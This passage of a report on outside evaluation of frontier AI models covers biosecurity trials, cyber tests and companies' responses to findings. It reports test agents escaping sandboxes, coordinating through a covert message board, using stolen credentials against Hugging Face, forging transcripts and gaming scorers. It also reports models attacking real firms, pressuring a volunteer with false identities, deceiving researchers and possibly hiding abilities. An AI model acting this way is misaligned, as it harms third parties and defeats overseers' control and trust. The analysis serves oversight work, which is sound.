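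The researchers combined the results of all the tasks to look for a smaller effect. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

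Tacit knowledge explains part of the gap between this trial and the quizzes. The first task was to dilute a yellow dye accurately with a micropipette, and so many people failed that on the second day the researchers loosened the requirement for moving on. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Assembling DNA caused more trouble, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. These errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, and newer models may not make them.

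### What the trial leaves open

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, so their work was easier than a real attacker's would be. But the trial may understate the risk, because its models are now well over a year old and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than beginners, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that trials with expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success on a new research problem is harder to define than success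 on a known procedure.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million and another leading biology test $2.9 million. At these prices, finding staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and Righetti thinks good operations staff are the hardest to find. They have to get ethics approval, stock the laboratory and keep 153 participants coming back for 39 sessions.

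Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Until the next trial's results came in, a company would be releasing models based on tests that might be misleading. He accepts this risk where the company can tighten its safeguards later. The approach doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

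### Checking a company's claim that a model is safe

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60 percent on a biology test and concludes that the model is safe to release. That conclusion may be reasonable if experts score 80 percent, but it needs much more support if they score 22 percent. Readers also need to know what score would have led the company to conclude that the model was unsafe to release, and whether it chose that threshold before seeing the result, because without a threshold it could have released the model whatever the score.

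Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three companies' reports for this kind of information. They applied STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria that McCaslin had helped write, to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies had not broken any promise to follow it. The companies also had a chance to dispute the findings.

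No report included an example test question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusion wrong. For any single test, Google DeepMind's report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 relevant criteria, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The VCT comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

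OpenAI had used that easier version too, in which only one answer is correct. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent on it, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. On SecureBio's stricter version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report could not have known that the improvement might not show up in the easier format. Anthropic described its private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in so little detail that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

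Reporting has since improved in places. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a virology test in the stricter format, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evidence for its "High" biological risk threshold from the evidence for "Critical". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model's score on SecureBio's pathogen test as 61 percent, against an expert baseline of 31 percent. It also warns that its VCT result leaves out the 172 questions that need images. SecureBio now publishes its own reports, which state when it had access and which versions it tested.

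The claims that need checking have also changed. When models knew less than experts, a company could argue that its model was unable to help. Now it has to argue that safeguards will stop the model from helping, so an expert's quiz score is no longer the relevant comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's refusal test, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. This shows that OpenAI could have done better, but not whether 90 percent would be enough. SecureBio doesn't expect there to be a single clear line between safe and dangerous biological ability.

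### Few specialists and secret findings

The same few specialists appear throughout this work. Righetti helped to lead the Active Site trial and co-wrote the comparison of company reports. SecureBio writes tests that companies use, evaluates the companies' models and co-wrote the uplift study, which was based partly on its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier award from CAISI in the United States. A government that wants a second opinion on SecureBio's work may struggle to find qualified reviewers with no connection to SecureBio.

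Governments also have information that private evaluators lack. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to obtain biological weapons and where they failed, but they keep most of this information classified. Without it, an outside evaluator might spend months testing a step that no real attacker finds difficult. Government institutes can bring in people with security clearance, but they can't publish what those people know. Active Site partly solved this problem by putting national security experts on its advisory board, where they could comment on the design without explaining everything behind their advice.

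The board also weighed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. One board member represented the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, which had helped pay for the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, and the trial's plan was public before it began, which would have made it awkward to suppress the result. But whoever decides what is too dangerous to publish shouldn't have a commercial interest in the decision.

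SecureBio withholds material about any topic on its list of those a model should refuse, as well as material that advisers from universities, civil society and governments consider hazardous. It doesn't let companies remove findings for being unfavourable, and it says whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra, inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version without guardrails, in a secure setting. It kept the details within the testing group. Turner reports that the public got only the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

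The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the prompts and answers could have given someone a dangerous idea. But it leaves readers with a reassuring sentence from two unnamed experts whom the company chose, and no way to tell how hard the experts tried or how close the model came.

OpenAI could have safely revealed some of this, such as how many hours the experts spent and what result would have alarmed them. It could also have let an independent evaluator with the right clearance read the full report and say publicly whether the verdict follows from it. STREAM already allows for this. When a company left out a detail for security reasons, Reed and colleagues gave it credit if a third party had vouched for the missing part.

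## Testing for offensive security: Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and the Hugging Face incident

Evaluators testing whether a model can hack have an advantage over SecureBio's biologists because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers. The evaluators can let the model attack a practice target and see whether it gets in. But the model is then running real attacks, often with its safeguards off. In 2026, models in tests run by OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI targeted real people and organisations.

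### From puzzles to simulated networks

The basic test is a capture-the-flag challenge, which human security specialists also use for training. The evaluator hides secret text, the "flag", on another machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. To check the result, the evaluator only has to compare two pieces of text, which is much easier than judging a virology plan. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began with 40 such challenges in February 2025. Anthropic has since added tests of whether a model can find new vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use.

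Short challenges mostly measure single skills. A real intruder has to find a way in, work out what the network contains, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover when a step fails. Evaluators test these skills together in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. UK AISI uses both formats. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, alongside multi-step attack simulations. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. By May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a simulation called "The Last Ones". Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

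Designing these tests takes people who would make good attackers. A vulnerability researcher has to know whether a task is solvable and recognise an unexpected solution. Someone who has run attack exercises against real companies knows which steps slow intruders down, and can make the simulated network difficult in the same places. Engineers have to build that network so that it looks real from the inside but the model can't get out of it. Someone with defensive experience has to judge what a successful attack in the test would mean for a hospital or bank that patches its software and monitors its network.

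A model that gets the flag through a fault in the test has shown some ingenuity, but it may not have the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore still has to read the transcript, the record of everything the model did, which can run to millions of tokens in a long simulation.

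### What GPT-6 Astra could do

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model, the forerunner of the GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
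| Challenges on real products | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The last test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular sets an objective but plants no flaw, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. Astra found several, including one in a widely used database system.

Irregular had sorted these challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but the models' results mostly didn't match its predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent. Only the results for the top tier, "Elite", matched the predictions, since neither model solved any of those challenges. Human expectations seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for a model, so a company shouldn't set a safety threshold on the assumption that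 a model will fail at hard tasks if it fails at medium ones.

Interpreting a success takes care too. Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past that barrier in an ordinary browser. Astra also improved very little at evasion, so a company that monitors its network closely may still have a good chance of catching an attacker who uses Astra.

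Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reported that in its own investigation Astra had escaped a browser's barrier and run commands on the computer underneath, and had combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. The company decided that the model met its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Anyone who relied on Irregular's results alone would have underestimated the model, but this doesn't mean that Irregular did poor work, because the two investigations may have used different settings or budgets.

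Cyber tests also go out of date faster than biology tests. Scores on SecureBio's virology test climbed gradually over a year and a half, whereas the success rate on Irregular's real-product challenges more than doubled from Sol to Astra. UK AISI found that the length of the tasks models can complete in its narrow suite was doubling every few months. Real products also change: Irregular is reporting the flaws Astra found to the companies responsible, and once they fix them, the next model will face a different test.

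These tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. Evaluators also want to know whether it will attack without permission. In September 2026, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized software supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks slip malicious code into a component that other people install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the targets were simulated volunteers who maintain open-source software.

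Socket also describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, but Astra was more likely to search for passwords and other credentials. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol in general but worse when a hacker's habits are useful. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they ran.

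### A security firm and a government institute

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, works for the companies whose models it tests. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model and at least one older model for comparison, running thousands of simulations or more. The companies get results in time to use them before a release, but Irregular has little time to follow up on odd ones.

UK AISI depends on AI companies for early access to their models, and has voluntary agreements with several, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Some let it switch off filters that ordinary customers can't. It doesn't need the companies' fees, so it can also study models whose makers never asked for a test. In 2026 it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released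 four to seven months earlier. This gives defenders only a few months before criminals can download models with similar abilities.

UK AISI is part of the government, so it can use national security information to decide which attacks to worry about. It has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence. When the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the department responsible employed one AI researcher, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

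Cyber testers should be easier to recruit than virologists, because nearly every large organisation employs security specialists. But evaluators have to compete for them with those organisations and with AI companies. A government institute or a nonprofit will probably struggle to match what a good vulnerability researcher can earn elsewhere. A commercial firm can charge its clients enough to pay more, but it then depends on those clients.

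The dependence may also affect how a firm writes about its clients. Irregular, for example, acknowledges OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" in its article on Astra. UK AISI has no paying clients, but its findings go to AI companies, national security partners and other countries' institutes as well as the public, according to a UK government factsheet. The two organisations differed sharply in how candidly they described their own failures in 2026, which came to light after a larger one at OpenAI.

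### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had switched off its production filters to measure the models' full abilities. It put each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

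But the agents all installed software from the same internal store. They found a way to leave one another messages in it and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

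OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to its later technical report, agents had started leaving each other notes during training in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the software store crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board, and within a day agents had built another.

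Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, agents in a later run set off an alert inside OpenAI. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21 and later shut down the research model.

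### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, recognising that the attack was outside their task but expecting it to help the group.

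Much of the trouble began because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into using the vulnerability that the agent has to use. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

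OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An evaluator can protect itself against agents that are only looking for solutions by hiding the answers better. But agents trying to defeat the scorer have a reason to attack whatever system does the checking, including the evaluator's own.

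The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. Some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained such forgeries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they might have missed more skilful forgeries. Evaluators usually treat a transcript as a faithful record, but they can no longer assume this when the model can break into the system that keeps it.

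The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits to have AI agents read the transcripts. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators said they could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

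OpenAI chose the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, none of which covered whether its safeguards were adequate, how well it had responded or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stood by their conclusions. To its credit, OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. But the missed warnings in May, June and early July are known only from OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not check. OpenAI was candid in publishing them, but outsiders can't tell whether it missed others.

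### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. In six of them, the first in April, Claude models had reached the internet through Irregular's test environment and broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company noticed for three months, nor did the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

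In the most serious case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web domain for the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In every run it eventually identified the system as real but continued. In a different test, a newer research model stopped on its own when it identified the system as real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test because of a coincidence of names.

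Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* appeared only after the affected customers had made their own statements, a delay Irregular described as a matter of respect. It traces the issue to a single scenario, although Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular also argues that the main incident reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour because the target was poorly protected. That may be true of the models' abilities, but a model continuing an attack after identifying its target as a real company is surely worth reporting, and readers learned of it from Anthropic rather than Irregular.

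UK AISI had an incident of its own in late July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with the filters off and internet access deliberately allowed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute published these counts, named both developers and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

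### Running the tests safely

Giving agents internet access during tests is risky, as these cases show, but real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model. Irregular still considers controlled access necessary for some scenarios. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for it and is building finer controls into its ranges. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents download the tools they need from approved sources and block everything else, although OpenAI's agents escaped through such a source.

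Evaluators can make agents somewhat less likely to go beyond the intended task by checking that every task has a solution. UK AISI had also misconfigured some of its instructions, so agents wrongly concluded that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. Clear limits in the instructions should also help, and they take almost no effort to add. But some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, so instructions can only supplement physical and technical barriers.

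Hacking tests are hard to monitor as they run because the model is supposed to do things that would alarm an ordinary security system. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An automated monitor would need a list of the machines in the exercise so that it could raise the alarm when the model touches any other. It would also need to alert someone who will act, since OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue.

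OpenAI found that running agents with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but outside evaluators have spent years asking for access to models without the usual safeguards. Tests with that access are the most informative and also the most dangerous.

### Evaluators as targets

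Evaluators hold confidential material that criminals and spies would like to steal. METR sorts the company material it handles into four levels. The third includes keys to unreleased models and to models without safeguards, and the fourth covers secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Irregular has details of unrepaired flaws in widely used products. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but it has no way to take back stolen details of how to break into a database.

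METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, a researcher put a web application written by AI on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the application silently turned off the login check. An intruder found the server, obtained a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The extra traffic didn't stand out because METR's own tests use so many tokens. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to notice and no spending limit.

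In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems with the help of AI agents and tried to trick its staff. METR had meanwhile put a faulty search function online that could expose unpublished test data. The database behind it was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included output from some sensitive models. An independent researcher found the fault and reported it. The attackers had probed the same function, though METR saw no sign that they had worked out how to exploit it.

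METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. Publishing the details was useful to other evaluators, and somewhat brave because METR needs companies to trust it with their secrets.

The incidents also show the limits of security certification. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an outside auditor judged its security controls to be suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II audit checks whether the controls work over a period of months. In March, METR's controls failed because a researcher was working outside them on a personal server, a problem that a review of the controls' design could easily miss. Before handing over unreleased models, companies could reasonably ask for evidence from a Type II audit and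 for regular attempted break-ins by outside specialists. METR (2026) had already committed in February to security testing and audits at least once a year.

Such certificates mainly concern keeping intruders out, but a cyber evaluator also has to keep the model in. Anthropic now thinks that test environments should increasingly meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. That is better than treating a practice network as harmless, but it may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own research systems. It would be safer to treat the model under test as a skilled intruder who is already inside, and to use several barriers that don't share a weakness. The model may also gather information about its evaluator. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by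 name, inferred the identity of one operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Strict security requirements would be expensive for small evaluators, and a company could use them as an excuse to keep out an evaluator it disliked. One way to reduce the expense is for evaluators to work on the company's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. The evaluator then holds less that could be stolen but depends more on the company. Another way is to scale the requirements to what the evaluator will hold, and METR's four levels offer a starting point. An evaluator testing a public model would need fairly little protection, while one running an unreleased model without safeguards would need protection close to the developer's own.

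OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests, and when a test has to stop. If companies published such requirements in advance, an evaluator turned away on security grounds could show whether it had met them.

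## Whether findings change what companies do

An evaluator can be expert, independent and secure and still have no effect if the company ignores its findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies act on outsiders' findings, and found none for most of the serious ones (*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Belfer Center, Harvard, November 18, 2026).

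### How the researchers counted

Casper and his co-authors started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided these into 1,120 distinct findings and excluded most of them as untrackable, keeping only adverse, empirical findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that it never accepted the standard.

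| | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse and trackable | 211 |
| Trackable findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 (19%) |
| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with an adequate public response from the company | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

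The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

This definition is demanding. For example, SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra came too late for the study, but they led OpenAI to replace a version that helped users get around DNA screening, which is the kind of change the study looked for. The response would qualify if OpenAI publicly credited SecureBio's finding for the update, but not if it described the same update as routine safety training.

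The outside review of gpt-oss probably wouldn't qualify either, because the reviewers changed an experiment, and the definition requires a change to the model, its safeguards or who can use it. Anthropic's corrections to its risk reports after METR's reviews would be excluded for the same reason.

### What public silence can hide

A company may have good reasons to fix a problem quietly. Describing a new safeguard in detail can help attackers get around it. Crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own staff missed something. In other cases, the staff may have found the problem first. Developers also fix many weaknesses by training the next model differently, which leaves no single change to announce. For findings published in August 2026, companies had less than four months to respond before the study came out.

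The sample of reports may also be skewed. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat an evaluator's results as confidential if the model is still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish. If a finding were so alarming that OpenAI abandoned the model, the evaluator would need OpenAI's written permission to publish it, so the 449 reports could be missing some of the most important successes of outside testing. The same clause could hide failures, if a company ignored a warning about a model it used only internally.

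A simple calculation shows how much hidden activity it would take to change the picture. If companies quietly dealt with a share *h* of the 154 unanswered findings, the true response rate was

(25 + 154*h*) / 179

Of the 179 significant-risk findings, 25 have a documented fix. For companies to have responded properly to half of the findings, they would also need to have fixed about 65 of the other 154, or 42 percent, without public credit, which is possible. For a response rate of 90 percent, they would need to have quietly fixed 137, or 89 percent, which is much harder to believe. These figures assume that all 25 documented fixes work, and some may not.

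The study concludes that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings. The lack of public evidence is a problem even if companies are privately diligent, because the public can't distinguish a diligent company from a careless one.

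Companies could largely settle whether outside findings change what they do by keeping a log of those findings. The log would record when the company received each finding, what staff already knew, what they changed or why they declined to, and whether a later test confirmed the fix. An independent auditor could check the log and publish totals without revealing the details. Few outsiders could do this today because, as Charnock and colleagues note, most third-party evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to ask for such records.

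Evaluators could also test whether their reports make a difference without the company's help. They could find a set of similar weaknesses, report a randomly chosen half, and retest all of them on the next version. Suppose the model initially fails on 40 percent of prompts in both halves. If failures then drop to 5 percent for the reported weaknesses and 30 percent for the others, the reports probably made a difference. If both drop to 5 percent, general progress is the better explanation. The evaluators would have to limit this to minor weaknesses, because it would be irresponsible to withhold a dangerous one from the company.

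The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A duty to reply to each serious finding by a deadline would do the most to stop companies from leaving findings unanswered. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to give a reason, and failing to reply would be a breach.

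### Models that companies held back or changed

Companies have sometimes made large changes to a release for safety reasons. In the clearest cases, their own tests were decisive.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

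OpenAI cited its own results for the cancellation, but outside events may also have influenced the decision. The Hugging Face incident two months earlier and UK AISI's September results on unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra both gave OpenAI reason to take a bad score on scope more seriously.

A different internal finding delayed the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model and added more safety testing after determining that it might reach the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

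OpenAI released the model on September 3 after concluding that it met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, and that OpenAI reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Irregular's outside tests had given less reason for caution than OpenAI's own tests.

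Anthropic had made a similar choice in spring 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it based this decision on its own testing. UK AISI's results from simulated networks corroborated the company's finding.

Outside findings have led to narrower changes. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best example, because OpenAI repaired the model and SecureBio could test the repair before launch. OpenAI also said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). But UK AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the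 model anyway, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

Internal tests have more influence, partly because staff see a model months before most outsiders do and can repeat the tests that managers doubt. By the time an outside evaluator reports a problem, the company has often settled on a launch date, and fixing the problem costs much less than cancelling the launch. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68 percent of the 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards were internal.

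These cases also show that the Belfer figures leave out how companies respond to their own tests. A company could cancel a dangerous model because of those tests and still score zero on responding to outsiders. OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to run those two evaluations or act on the results.

### Who has to prove what

In each of these cases, the company intended to release the model unless someone found a good enough reason not to. Some critics who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think evaluators make this worse.

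Some critics of third-party evaluation point out that leading AI experts warned in 2023 that the technology could cause human extinction, while disagreeing about how likely that is and how to prevent it. For that reason, the critics argue, a company should have to show that its work is safe before going ahead. Evaluators look for specific dangers in a model that the company is already preparing to sell, and if they find none, or run out of time, the release proceeds. The critics add that test results can protect people only if some rule stops dangerous models, and that the money and talent in evaluation should have gone into campaigning for such a rule.

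The complaint about wasted effort is the weaker part of the criticism. A law against dangerous models needs people who can recognise them, and it may be easier to pass if those people already exist. Evaluators can also supply evidence that persuades legislators to act.

The complaint about the burden of proof is stronger. American drug law once had a similar default. From 1938 a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the government objected. Since 1962 it has had to wait for the government's approval. Both systems keep a drug off the market if tests show it is deadly, but they differ in how they treat unclear evidence, which is the usual situation for AI.

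### Why a clean test doesn't prove safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a well-protected network has shown that it can, but a model may fail because the evaluator gave it the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI.

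Their best example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of them. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had approved the model based on the first result would have badly underestimated what it could do.

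A negative result can still be good evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and *d* the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the test gives no false alarms, the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, a clean result from a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent, a clean result lowers it to about 41 percent. Running many tests helps little if they all miss the same dangerous models.

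The argument depends on whether evaluators can know how good their tests are. They can make a reasonable attempt for misuse by people, because they only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they can use versions without safeguards or retrain the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle if nobody steals the weights, but they doubt that evaluators could match a hostile government with its own specialists and classified knowledge.

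A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case. It might use abilities that testers failed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on the test. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of the task, but they can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. They can also set up a "honeypot", a situation in which the model seems able to cause harm unnoticed. If the model tries to cause harm, it has revealed a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

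One way to estimate *d* for such cases would be to train a model to hide an ability and see whether evaluators who don't know the secret can find it. This would expose weak methods, but a model that learned to hide something on its own might do it differently, so methods that worked in the exercise could still fail in practice.

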